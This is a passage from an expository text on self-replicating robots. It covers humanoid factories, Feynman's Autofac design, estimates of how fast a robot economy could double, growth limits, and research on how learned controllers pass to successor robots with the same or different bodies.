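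On September 12, 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou designed to make more than 10,000 humanoids a year. The company says a robot can leave the line every ten minutes. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out that this is the time between finished robots, since many are on the line at once. UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its own robots do.

UBTECH's robots seem to do mostly the carrying. Its wheeled robots load, sort and deliver materials, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*. Specialized machines, robot arms and people do most of the precision assembly. China's wider supply network provides the batteries, motors, bearings, sensors and electronics. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its latest walking robots were at most half as efficient as human workers, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies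 China.

The carmaker XPeng started its own line in Guangzhou the same month, and the first finished robot walked off it. TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026) reports XPeng's claim that it has automated more than 80% of the line's core processes. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* cautions that one robot does not demonstrate volume production, which XPeng planned to reach by the end of 2026.

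An earlier line in Guangdong, which opened in March, had a target of one robot every 30 minutes, according to CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes* (2026). The industry blog Xpert.Digital says people there still wired delicate electronics and clamped finished robots into test equipment by hand.

So far, robots have taken over part of the labor of making robots. Even if they did all the assembly at one of these factories, the factory would not achieve closure, because it would still depend on outside suppliers for its motors and chips. None of the companies has announced that its robots can build another factory, which self-replication would require.

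### The Autofac

Carl Feynman's Autofac, proposed in 2024 and named after the machines in Philip K. Dick's story, is an unbuilt design for a much smaller system. It is designed from the start to use vitamins (parts supplied from outside) and to make everything else out of steel.

The Autofac is a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kg and filled with robot arms and small machine tools. It takes in about 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and uses 3 kilowatts of electricity. It first builds an empty shed against its own far door, then spends about a month making and installing the contents. This produces a second working Autofac and leaves a can of scrap and used lubricant. Each machine should make at least seven copies before it wears out. Between copies, it can make custom metal parts for sale.

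The controlling software would mostly run in a distant data center. An AI model that processes images and language would make the judgments a machinist makes, such as how to clamp a part or whether a cut has gone wrong. Ordinary software would do the arithmetic, keep track of thousands of tasks and turn designs into tool movements. Problems the AI couldn't solve would go to a person, and every Autofac would receive the answer. An Autofac and its successor connect to the same shared store, so the controller isn't copied from one to the other.

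Feynman estimated the replication time from human labor. A machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in a machine shop, a figure that a professional machinist confirmed. Feynman then made three adjustments:

1. The Autofac's tools are one-fifth of normal size, and smaller tools finish proportionally smaller parts sooner, so the time falls to one-fifth.
2. The machine works day and night, which cuts it to a quarter of that.
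3. Robot arms are clumsier than people, which doubles it.

The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or one-tenth of a year, which is about five weeks. This depends on the guess that the arms are clumsy enough to take twice as long as a person. If they took ten times as long, the result would be six months.

Critics mostly objected to the vitamins. By weight, Feynman wanted 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. One critic thought he had badly underestimated the effort that goes into that last 2%. Feynman replied that he had scaled the proportions from the American economy, and agreed that the vitamins were worth far more per kilogram than the steel. This doesn't really answer the objection, because 98% closure by weight could still leave most of the cost and difficulty outside the machine.

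Other critics pointed out that machine shops wear out hard carbide cutting tools, which the Autofac can't make. Feynman proposed going back to steel cutters, which the machine could soften, sharpen and harden again. When critics brought up the many special alloys in modern machinery, he thought a few would be enough, but was unsure which. He did not expect the Autofac to make its own computer chips.

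Critics also objected that a machine restricted to steel should lose to ordinary industry, since manufacturers use carbide and plastic because they are cheaper overall. Feynman replied that he wanted simplicity so that the machine could replicate quickly. Once a machine produces more value than it consumes, a shorter replication time matters more than efficiency, because the number of machines grows so quickly. This argument is reasonable if the machine reaches that point, but the critics doubted that it would. One accepted that a version with bought electronics was technically feasible, and had been for decades with a human operator, but thought it could not compete on price.

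Supervision is another problem. One critic had worked for a company that spent more than ten years trying to automate its machining fully. Its machines commonly ran for six hours or more without anyone touching them, but some equipment still needed frequent attention. Feynman's plan needs the AI to provide nearly all of that attention. This was harder to believe in 2024 than it is now, though AI's ability to do physical work reliably is still much less developed than its ability to write software.

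### How fast a robot economy might double

The Autofac estimate is about one small machine with many outside suppliers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, considers a whole economy of factories, machines and robots that can collectively make more of themselves. This avoids most of the vitamin problem, because the chip factories are part of what replicates. Forethought tentatively estimates that such an economy might take about a year to double for the first time. The estimate assumes today's physical technology, plus cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

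The main method compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value produced per year

In 2022, American manufacturing produced 2.6 units of value for every 5.4 units of physical capital. If all that output were new factories and machines, replacing the capital would take 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. Forethought thinks that good AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to roughly six months to a year.

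The 2.1-year estimate assumes that new machines produce nothing until the whole stock has doubled. If every new machine went to work immediately, the estimate would fall to about 1.4 years. Manufacturing also depends on mines, power stations and transport, whose capital is not included in the 5.4 figure. Including that capital would lengthen the estimate, as would accounting for the replacement of worn-out equipment.

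The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, with twice the average worker's productivity, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes the factories already exist. Companies now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production, but if robots doubled every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in one. Building factories very quickly also costs extra. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace expensive human planning and design. It puts less weight on this method than on the first.

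Both methods use prices to stand in for physical production, and both assume that robots can do all the manual work, which is the hardest step. Forethought calls its note rough, and its conclusion is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Chinese output is growing faster. Exame's *China abre 1ª fábrica do mundo que produz um robô humanoide* (2026) gives official figures of 635,056 robots in the first seven months of 2026, up 28.5% in a year. At that rate, annual output would double in a little under three years.

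The initial doubling time might shorten. In most industries, costs fall as companies gain experience, so Forethought expects robots to take half as long to make after their number has doubled one to five times.

### What doubling produces, and what stops it

If the doubling time T stays constant, a population that starts with N0 robots grows to

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

after time t. Starting with 1,000 robots, a doubling time of one year and one of one month give very different results:

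| Time | T = one year | T = one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,000 | 4.1 million |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 17 billion |
| 3 years | 8,000 | 69 trillion |
| 10 years | 1 million | 10³⁹ |

The last number is impossible. If each robot weighed 100 kg, the monthly population would outweigh the Earth after five and a half years. The formula describes only early growth, before a resource runs out.

Cooperation can make that early part faster. In the lunar study, a factory takes a year to build another. If each one works only on its own copy, there are 512 after ten years, including the first year of setting up. If all of them work together on one copy at a time, two factories finish the next in six months, three finish the one after that in four months, and so on. After ten years there are about 12,000 factories, producing over a million tons a year. But this would require thousands of factories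 to share one construction job without getting in each other's way.

Available energy is one limit on the robot population. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. A population of 1,000 would reach that number after about 37 doublings, which would take 37 years if it doubled every year and 37 months if it doubled every month. It would reach practical limits much sooner. Feynman imagined a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years. At 3 kilowatts each, they would use 3 terawatts, close to the world's present electricity generation, so they would have to build wind turbines on that scale as well as copies of themselves.

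Lack of space can also slow growth. If factories fill a flat area, those in the middle soon run out of room, and only those at the edge can expand. The population then grows roughly as the square of time. Freitas and Zachary thought that transport routes through the complex could keep the inner factories supplied and delay this slowdown.

Machines also wear out, so each must make more than one working copy during its life, on average, for the population to grow. Its tools must stay accurate enough for the copies to work, and precision can be lost from one generation to the next. The supply of human help also limits growth. If the number of Autofacs doubles every five weeks and the number of people answering their questions stays the same, each machine's share of help halves every five weeks.

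For robots like those in the desert, the vitamins would probably run out first. Suppose each new robot needs one kit of chips, sensors and motors, and suppliers make a million kits a year. Starting with 1,000 robots, a population that doubles every year reaches this limit in about the tenth year, when it has about a million robots. A population that doubles every month reaches it in about seven months. From then on, the faster population can add only a million robots a year, however quickly they work, and after ten years it has about 9.5 million. Replicating twelve times as fast therefore produces about nine times as many robots. Once the limit is reached, the kit suppliers decide how fast the population grows, which gives them a means of controlling it.

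## How learned knowledge reaches a successor

Chips and motors may be scarce, but learned knowledge is cheap to copy. A robot built from a description still inherits none of it unless something adds it, so designers have to choose a channel. Researchers have tried five:

| Channel | What the parent sends | What the successor must share | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Every weight in its controller | The same network architecture, sensors and motors | The experience behind the weights |
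| Imitation | Its outputs in many example situations | Inputs and outputs with the same meaning | Skills the examples don't cover |
| Write-back | Learned values, entered in the description | A rule that matches each value to a part of the body | Values with no place in the description |
| Recorded trials | Settings it tried, with their scores | The same settings and a similar body | Accuracy, since the scores come from another body |
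| Shared store | Weight changes or raw experience | Usually the same model of robot | Lessons that only a few robots need |

### Copying the weights

To copy a whole controller, a computer copies every weight in the parent's network to the same position in the successor's. This is fast even for large networks. Three billion weights at two bytes each take up 6 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 48 seconds.

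The two networks need the same architecture, meaning the same units connected in the same way, because a weight's effect depends on which connection it belongs to. The 5,000th weight might set how strongly a sensor in the left ankle affects the right hip. In a network with one extra unit, the 5,000th weight could belong to a different connection, and the copied controller would produce meaningless commands. The bodies have to match too, but even robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration.

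The weights also do not record the experience that produced them. A desert robot could inherit a gentle grip without any record of the clamps its parent cracked, just as Xie's software machines inherited tools without the reasons their parents had made them. If the grip later seemed wrong, the successor could not check the evidence for it.

Exact copying also depends on digital hardware. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, contrasts digital computing with a kind he calls mortal. Digital chips need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but the same model runs identically on any of them, so it can outlive every machine it runs on. An analog chip could use far less power by computing directly with physical quantities such as voltages, but its training would exploit the quirks of that particular chip. The learned settings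 would not work properly on another chip, so the knowledge would be lost when the original failed.

An older analog computer could still teach a younger one to mimic its outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". Digital machines can copy their knowledge and also pool it. Thousands of identical copies can train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The averaging works only if the copies share an architecture and start from the same weights.

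A lineage of robots with analog controllers would therefore save battery power but have to teach every new robot. Hinton's argument is theoretical, and a robot's knowledge might not be entirely lost with its hardware. In *Hinton*, a blogger who writes as the gears to ascension (2023) speculated that an AI system could be trained to convert a scan of the old chip into settings for a new one. The copy would be inexact, but training the new chip to mimic the old one's outputs could then correct it.

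### Imitating the parent's outputs

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2006, in which a small model learned to mimic a large group of models.

Distillation usually passes on more than the teacher's final choice. Suppose a parent robot has three ways to get down a loose slope: sideways, in a zigzag or straight down. Its network gives them scores of 4, 3 and 0. The usual formula turns a score z_i into a probability:

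p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. At T = 2, they are 57%, 35% and 8%. A student trained on these "soft targets", instead of only the answer "sideways", also learns that a zigzag is nearly as good and that going straight down is a bad idea. Raising the temperature makes the differences among the less likely options easier to learn from. It also weakens the training signal, so programmers usually multiply this part of the error by T² to compensate.

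Soft targets can help a student network learn from much less data. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton and two colleagues, describes a test on a speech recognition network with 85 million weights. Trained on the full data set, the network correctly classified 58.9% of short slices of unfamiliar speech. Trained on only 3% of the data with ordinary right-or-wrong answers, it reached 44.5%. With the same 3% and soft targets from the fully trained network, it reached 57.0%, recovering most of the accuracy that the other 97% of the data had added.

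The student can have a different architecture from the teacher and run on different hardware, as long as its inputs and outputs mean the same thing as the teacher's. This makes distillation useful when a successor has a newer chip or a smaller network than its parent. Students with the same architecture as their teacher sometimes outperform it, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*.

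However, the student learns only from the situations in its training examples. If none of them includes a clamp jammed with sand, it may never learn how its parent handles one. It also learns the parent's mistakes, and the examples can carry unwanted traits that nobody notices. Training also takes time, since even the 3% sample in the speech experiment contained about 20 million examples. A robot could still start work on its first day if a computer trained its network while its parent built the body.

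### Writing lessons back into the description

Writing back the desert robots' grip meant changing one number in the description from 40 to 25. Writing back a whole controller is harder when successors can have different bodies. Each learned weight needs a definite place in the description, and the program that builds the next controller has to match that weight to the correct part of the new body.

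Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Lamarck's Revenge* for simulated robots whose bodies and controllers both evolve. They published a revised version later that year as *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*. Each robot has up to ten modules: a core, bricks and motorized hinges. An oscillator made of artificial neurons swings each hinge back and forth, and neighboring oscillators influence one another. The weights set each oscillator's rhythm and how strongly neighbors influence each other, which together produce the robot's gait.

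The description places the robot on a grid of 21 by 21 squares with the core in the middle. A hinge can occupy any of the other 440 squares. For each square, the description stores 14 weights: one for the hinge's own oscillator, 12 for links to hinges in nearby squares and one for a link to another hinge in the same square. To build a controller, the program reads the weights from each hinge's square. This mapping is invertible, so after the robot has learned, the program can write each new weight back into the square it came from.

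The description holds 440 × 14 = 6,160 numbers, far more than a ten-module robot can use. The unused numbers stay in the description, and a descendant with a hinge in a different place may use some of them.

Each generation went through the same steps:

1. The program combined and mutated the body descriptions of two parents. The child received the controller description of the fitter parent, with random changes.
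2. The newborn learned by trying 280 sets of weights. It began with the inherited set and nine variations on it, then tried nine rounds of 30 more.
3. The program scored the robot on its performance after learning.
4. In the Lamarckian version, the learned weights overwrote the inherited ones in the description. The Darwinian version skipped this step.
5. The 25 newborns joined the 25 best robots from the previous generation.

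The robots had to walk through two target points in 40 simulated seconds. Luo and colleagues ran the Lamarckian and Darwinian versions 20 times each, with 30 generations per run. By the end, average fitness was about 25% higher in the Lamarckian populations, which had reached the Darwinian populations' final level around generation 14. Stopping there would have saved 2.24 million learning trials over the 20 runs.

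Lamarckian newborns also performed better before they had done any learning. The inherited weights could instead have been no better at first but easier to improve, in which case the advantage would have appeared only after training.

The new robots were still not ready for work in the sense the full scenario requires. Mutation had altered their inherited weights, and each went through 280 trials before the program scored it. The experiment is good evidence that write-back gives simulated robots a head start, but it didn't test a population that stops training its new robots.

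Bodies in the Lamarckian populations became alike faster and ended up less varied. A learned controller tends to suit a body like the one it was learned in, so children that resembled their parents scored higher. The reduced variety did no harm on ground that never changed, but Luo and colleagues warn that such a population might not cope with new conditions.

In another version of the experiment, each newborn inherited a controller but got a random body. Later generations still gained more from learning than earlier ones, although the gains grew more slowly than when bodies evolved too. This suggests that the controllers had become better starting points even for unfamiliar bodies.

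An alternative to a table of every possible hinge position is to split the controller into a part that depends on the body and a part that does not. Robots with different shapes can then inherit the second part. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* (Jelisavcic, Glette and colleagues, 2019) used this approach in an earlier simulation.

### When conditions change between generations

Inherited lessons could hinder a robot if its environment changes after its parent learns them. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* by switching simulated robots between flat and rugged ground. The ground started out either flat or rugged and changed zero, two or five times in 30 generations. The team ran each version ten times in each of these six set-ups.

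Lamarckian inheritance did better in all six conditions. Its advantage was about 33% in the hardest condition, where the ground began rugged and changed five times. When the ground changed from flat to rugged, Lamarckian fitness dropped suddenly but recovered in the next generation. Darwinian fitness kept falling for another generation or two and did not recover easily. A change from rugged to flat ground caused no noticeable drop in fitness in either version.

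The team also measured how much fitness the surviving robots kept when the ground changed. Lamarckian robots kept more than Darwinian ones when they moved from rugged to flat ground, but their skills transferred less well in the other direction. Skills learned on rugged ground probably included most of those needed on flat ground.

The team then built four of the best robots and tested them on real flat and rugged surfaces. The Lamarckian robots lost about 35% of the fitness they had shown in simulation, and the Darwinian ones about 47%. All the inheritance had taken place in simulation, so the physical tests covered only the finished controllers, not inheritance from one physical robot to another.

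De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, tested a change that, unlike one from flat to rugged ground, required opposite behavior. Their simulated soft robots, which move by stretching and shrinking their blocks, had to travel right in one generation and left in the next. Newborns received no signal about which way to go. Weights that had carried a parent far to the right would carry its offspring just as far in the wrong direction, and Darwinian inheritance did better than Lamarckian inheritance.

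The team then added a single sensor input that indicated the goal direction, and Lamarckian inheritance again performed better. Over several generations, the controllers came to use this input to move well in both directions. Lamarckian inheritance also performed better on randomly rugged ground, no matter how much the ground changed between generations. De Bruin and colleagues concluded that inheriting learned control is worse only when the changes are both conflicting and unpredictable.

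This condition applies to the desert robots. A 25-newton grip would fail a successor sent to a site with new clamps that slip unless it grips them with 40 newtons. But if robots could tell old clamps from new ones, a successor could inherit both grips and use the right one for each clamp.

### Handing over recorded trials

A parent robot can pass on a record of its trials instead of a finished controller. Each entry pairs a set of controller settings with a score for how well they worked. The successor then has to decide how much weight to give scores measured on another body.

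De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2025), in *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics*, compared two ways of doing this in simulated modular robots. The robots learned by Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far. For any settings θ, the model predicts a score μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). The robot next tries the settings with the highest value of

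μ(θ) + 3σ(θ)

For example, settings with a predicted score of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 get a total of 13. Settings with a predicted score of 8 and an uncertainty of 2 get 14, so the robot tries those first. This way, the robot tries settings that might be very good, even if it knows little about them.

Each newborn had only 30 trials of its own. The team compared three ways of using them:

- **No inheritance of learning:** the robot spent all 30 trials searching for itself.
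- **Inheriting the scores:** the robot added all 30 of its parent's trials to its model without repeating them, marked them as uncertain, and then made 30 trials of its own.
- **Re-testing:** the robot tried its parent's five best settings on its own body, then spent the other 25 trials searching.

The researchers ran each combination 20 times, with two types of controller on four kinds of terrain. Re-testing five promising settings did best overall, even though it used up some of the successor's own trials. Accepting 30 old scores without re-testing often beat inheriting nothing.

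Inheritance mattered so much partly because 30 trials were too few to learn from scratch. Robots that inherited nothing did little better than the best of 30 random settings. Inheritance let each generation build on the last, and the benefit of learning grew over time. A lineage might therefore need only very short training periods, as long as each robot passed on its results.

Inheritance produced more successful offspring when their bodies differed from the parent's by a single change, but this advantage disappeared at two changes. When a mutation added a joint, that joint started with random settings, and when it removed one, the old settings were lost.

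A newborn robot can also inherit trials from robots other than its parent. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, De Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026) had each newborn repeat eight trials from the previous generation. In different versions, these came from its parent, the best robots, the robots with the most similar bodies, or robots picked at random. The newborns then continued learning up to a total of 50 trials. The team used four tasks, including catching and carrying a falling box.

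Robots that learned from others generally did better than robots that learned alone. A single random robot was the weakest teacher, and learning from one was not much better than having no teacher. One trial from each of eight robots tended to work better than eight trials from one robot, though the difference was only occasionally statistically significant. Robots with similar bodies were no better as teachers than the best performers, possibly because bodies in the population varied too little for similarity to matter.

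The team later retrained the best bodies from scratch with 500 trials each, and the differences between the methods disappeared. Inherited trials had given the robots better controllers when the number of training trials was small, but had not led to bodies with more potential. Learning well from few trials is still valuable for physical robots, because every trial takes time and can break something.

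### Pooling knowledge in a shared store

Family lines matter less when new robots can learn from any robot. They matter even less with a shared store, which combines what many robots have learned and loads the result into each new one. Robots can send the store either changes to their network weights or the experiences they learned from.

Averaging weight changes is the method in Hinton's argument. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed a version for mobile phones. A server sends the same weights to a group of devices. Each device k trains its copy on its own n_k examples and returns the new weights, w_k. The server then calculates

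w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) × w_k

where n is the total number of examples. Since all the copies started from the same weights, this is equivalent to averaging their changes. The raw data never leaves the devices, and the server repeats the process with the new weights.

Averaging can dilute a lesson that only one robot has learned. Suppose ten desert robots share a grip setting of 40 newtons, and one of them finds that 25 works better on old clamps. If the other nine leave the setting alone and all ten count equally, the average is 38.5. If that robot returns to 25 every round and the others still change nothing, the average will be about 26.8 after 20 rounds. If the others have new clamps that need 40, their training will keep raising it again. A real network spreads a lesson over many weights, but the same dilution can occur.

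McMahan and colleagues tested whether two networks must start from the same weights for averaging to work. They trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples, and averaged their weights. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it made much smaller errors on the full data set than either network alone.

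Averaging two robots' controllers can fail because networks can store the same skill in different places. In one robot, unit 1 might respond to loose sand and unit 2 to jammed clamps, while in another robot with the same architecture the roles are swapped. Both controllers work, but averaging them produces two units that each respond weakly to both conditions. Starting from the same weights makes it much more likely that each unit will take on the same role in every copy. Federated averaging begins every round from shared weights, but robots that learn separately for years might grow too different to average.

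*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023), whose stated aim is "One robot learns, the entire fleet learns", proposes combining robots' separately trained controllers by sending only their weights. This requires much less communication than sending the training data, which includes a lot of video for a robot with cameras.

Recent hardware experiments have instead pooled the robots' experience. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 two-armed robots that shared one controller. The robots sent records of their attempts at eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, along with occasional corrections by people, to a central computer. The computer used both successes and failures to improve the controller, then sent the updated version back to the robots. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of practice.

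*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar system with up to 96 robots. A central computer saves successful attempts and trains the controller to imitate them. When a robot fails, the computer takes the few seconds before the failure and searches the saved attempts for ones that went through a similar situation, often on other robots. It then trains the controller more heavily on those. The robots never imitate the failed actions, which only show where the controller needs practice. Without this search, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box fell from 86.7% to 64.2% in a test with 16 training robots.

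The researchers then loaded the controllers into two robots of the same model that had contributed no training data. On each of five tasks, these robots succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 attempts. They also did better than humans controlling the robots remotely. For phone packing, training on the experience of 96 robots had raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%.

These two robots are the closest examples so far of newborn robots that load their skills from a shared store. They worked well without any practice, despite small differences in hardware and calibration. But people had built them, and the controller was first trained on human demonstrations and corrections. During later training, people still judged whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the scene afterward. A population of robots running without people would need to do both jobs itself.

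The number of contributing robots also mattered. Training on the experience of only eight robots made the controller worse than its starting point on two of the tasks, possibly because they had not met enough different situations. A lone desert robot with one successor would have even less experience to pool. A large fleet can also lose lessons. The 96-robot system, for example, stores only recent successes, so the record of a rare problem and its solution eventually drops out. After that, the lesson survives only if later training doesn't erase it from the weights.

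## When the successor has a different body

The two robots that loaded their skills from a fleet of 96 and worked well without practice were the same model as the rest of the fleet. A lineage that improves its own design loses this advantage. If the desert robots begin to build successors with longer forearms, an extra joint or a better camera, each new robot gets a controller that its parent learned in a different body.

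Evolutionary roboticists call this a mismatch between body and brain. It can arise even when everything the newborn inherits came from successful robots. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, describes a newborn whose body has a motor that the inherited controller cannot drive. Eiben gives this kind of mismatch as the reason for the infancy stage in the Triangle of Life. If every new design needs an infancy, no lineage that redesigns itself can achieve the full scenario.

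### Why an inherited movement misses

Consider an arm that moves in a vertical plane and has only a shoulder and an elbow. The upper arm has length L1 and the forearm L2. The shoulder raises the upper arm to an angle a above the horizontal, and the elbow turns the forearm by a further angle b. Measured from the shoulder, the gripper is then at

x = L1 cos a + L2 cos(a + b)

y = L1 sin a + L2 sin(a + b)

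The parent has a 40 cm upper arm and a 30 cm forearm. It has learned to reach a certain panel clamp by setting its shoulder to 60° and its elbow to −60°, which makes the forearm level. Its successor has a 40 cm forearm:

| | Shoulder | Elbow | Where the gripper ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60° | −60° | 50 cm out, 34.6 cm up |
| Successor with the inherited angles | 60° | −60° | 60 cm out, 34.6 cm up |
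| Successor with corrected angles | 75° | −81° | 50 cm out, 34.6 cm up |

The inherited angles send the gripper 10 cm past the clamp, perhaps into the panel. The successor has to change both angles to reach the clamp, although only one part of the arm is different. The correction also varies from reach to reach, because the gripper always overshoots by 10 cm in the direction of the forearm, and that direction changes each time.

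The longer forearm also changes the forces. Holding a 2 kg tool with the forearm level takes a torque of 5.9 newton-metres at the parent's elbow and 7.8 at the successor's, before counting the successor's heavier forearm. If the inherited controller sets torques instead of angles, the new arm will sag. Legs are harder still, because they also have to keep the robot upright. *RecMorph* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same joint velocity can drive one body forward, steady another and destabilize a third.

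Geometric errors are the easiest to fix. Given the lengths of the new arm, software can calculate the joint angles that put the gripper in a given place, which is called inverse kinematics. The corrected row of the table is an example.

Changes in what the sensors pick up are harder to correct by calculation. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) trained a controller on recordings from one real arm with a two-jawed gripper, then used it without further training on a five-fingered hand. Inverse kinematics converted the commands, with the thumb and middle finger standing in for the two jaws. Even so, average progress through four household-style tasks fell from 89.3% to 54.4%, mostly because the wrist camera's images now showed an unfamiliar hand where the gripper had always been.

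The team then trained a version with the gripper masked out of the picture, and masked the new hand in the same way. This controller scored 88.0% with the original gripper and 81.8% with the hand. Removing the wrist camera instead reduced progress to 36.5%, even on the original hardware. The masked controller used the hand as a two-fingered gripper, so the other three fingers didn't help. A successor with better hardware may at best match its predecessor until it learns to use the improvements.

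### Keeping successors close to their parents

The simplest remedy is to change the body very little. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *H-Zero*, trained a walking controller in simulation on a single humanoid, the Unitree H1, and then ran it on other models. On the next generation of the H1, which weighs 30% more but has the same number of joints in its arms, waist and legs, the controller lasted for 99% of the test period on average. On nine other humanoids, it lasted for 4% to 28% of the period.

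A controller can keep a robot upright and still control its speed poorly, though. The team also tested a controller pretrained on several robots, and on the newer H1 it missed the commanded forward speed by an average of 17 cm per second. After 500 rounds of extra training on the H1, the error fell to 5.2 cm per second, slightly better than a controller trained from scratch for 50,000 rounds. So when the redesign is modest, a successor that inherits a controller seems to need only a little more training.

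A lineage could also spread a large change over several generations. If each successor's forearm were 1 cm longer than its parent's, each new robot would miss by only 1 cm. It could correct this on the job, and write-back would pass the correction on. The redesign would then take ten generations instead of one. Some changes, such as adding a third arm, can't be divided up like this.

Lamarckian inheritance already pushes populations toward small changes, as Luo and colleagues found, and this can prevent improvement. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (2017) describes the problem in simulated evolution. Body and controller become specialized to each other, so a new body tends to perform badly until its controller readapts, and selection may eliminate it before then. The paper proposes relaxing selection for a while on robots whose bodies have just changed.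 If the desert robots judged a new design by its first morning's work, they could reject a longer arm that would have worked better by the end of the month.

Keeping the body fixed also has a drawback. *The Dynamic of Body and Brain Co-Evolution* (2020) reports that simulated robots did significantly better when their bodies and controllers evolved together than when only their controllers evolved. When the experimenters froze bodies that had evolved successfully and evolved new controllers for them, the robots did no better than ones with hand-designed bodies, so the advantage did not come simply from finding a good body. Apparently the body has to keep changing along with the controller for either to reach its best, which is hard to reconcile with newborns that never adjust.

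### An archive of controllers

If a parent's controller doesn't fit, another robot's might. Le Goff, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Morpho-evolution with learning using a controller archive as an inheritance mechanism*, worked with simulated robots whose offspring often had different numbers of wheels, joints and sensors from either parent. They considered copying the parent's controller directly and dropped the idea, because parent and child would so rarely have matching parts. Instead, they built an archive, or "brain pool", sorted by type of body:

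1. The software counts the newborn's sensors and moving parts, and looks up that combination in the archive.
2. If there is a stored controller, the newborn starts learning from it. If there isn't, the newborn starts from random weights.
3. When the newborn has finished learning, its controller replaces the stored one if it works better.

With the archive, the robots learned faster and gained more from learning than when they started from scratch every time, and both advantages grew over the generations. In *Evaluation of Frameworks That Combine Evolution and Learning to Design Robots*, Li, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found that learning improved robots' performance only if offspring inherited the learned controller.

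Newborn robots still have to learn, even with the archive. *An Investigation of the Factors Influencing Evolutionary Dynamics* (Le Goff, Buchanan and Hart, 2024) describes a later version in which each newborn had a budget of 200 trials. One reason is that the archive records how many parts a robot has but not where they are. A robot with two wheels side by side and one with a wheel at each end would share an entry, though a command that drives one of them straight could turn the other. The stored controller has the right number of inputs and outputs, but is otherwise only a starting point for learning.

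Sorting more finely would give a closer match but leave more entries empty. With zero to four each of wheels, legs and sensors, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 types. Recording five possible positions for one of the parts would make that 625. The first robot of any new type finds nothing in the archive, so this method helps least with the most original designs.

### One controller for many bodies

A more ambitious remedy is to train one controller that takes both sensor readings and a description of the robot's body as input. If training covers enough different bodies, the network can learn how the right movement depends on the description. A new robot then only needs to supply its own description. This suits self-replicating robots well because the parent already has the description of the new robot's body.

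The largest test so far is *OmniAct*, a controller for robot arms that Fan, Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. It describes an arm by listing each joint's type, position, direction of movement and connections. The positions are measured from each camera, so the controller's network can relate the arm to the objects in the picture. The network then produces a movement for each joint on the list, so the same weights can drive arms with different numbers of joints.

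To train it, the team used software to generate about a million arm designs. A planning program then operated the arms in simulation to do simple jobs such as picking up objects and opening things. The final data set contains just over a million successful attempts by about 800,000 designs.

Software rejected 84.4% of the random designs because the arm collided with itself, and then 97.5% of the rest because they couldn't get their grippers into position to grasp ordinary objects. Only about four designs in a thousand passed both checks, so collecting a million must have taken roughly 250 million attempts. About one in 6,000 six-joint designs passed, compared with one in 150 eight-joint designs. The generator was supposed to produce realistic arms, so unguided changes to a body would probably fare at least as badly. But these checks need only a computer, so a parent could reject most bad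 successors in simulation, before using any metal or motors.

Fan and colleagues then tested the controller in simulation on arms and scenes that were not used in its training. It succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 attempts, compared with 57.9% for the best rival method. The planning program had already completed these simple tasks with the same arms, so the failures, more than a third of the attempts, were due to the controller rather than the arms.

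The rival model had trained on the same collection of arms but received no description of the body. It could still infer much about the body from its cameras, so in simulation the description added only about 5 percentage points. The variety of bodies mattered far more. OmniAct's success rate fell by 26.8 points when it trained on one-eighth as many designs.

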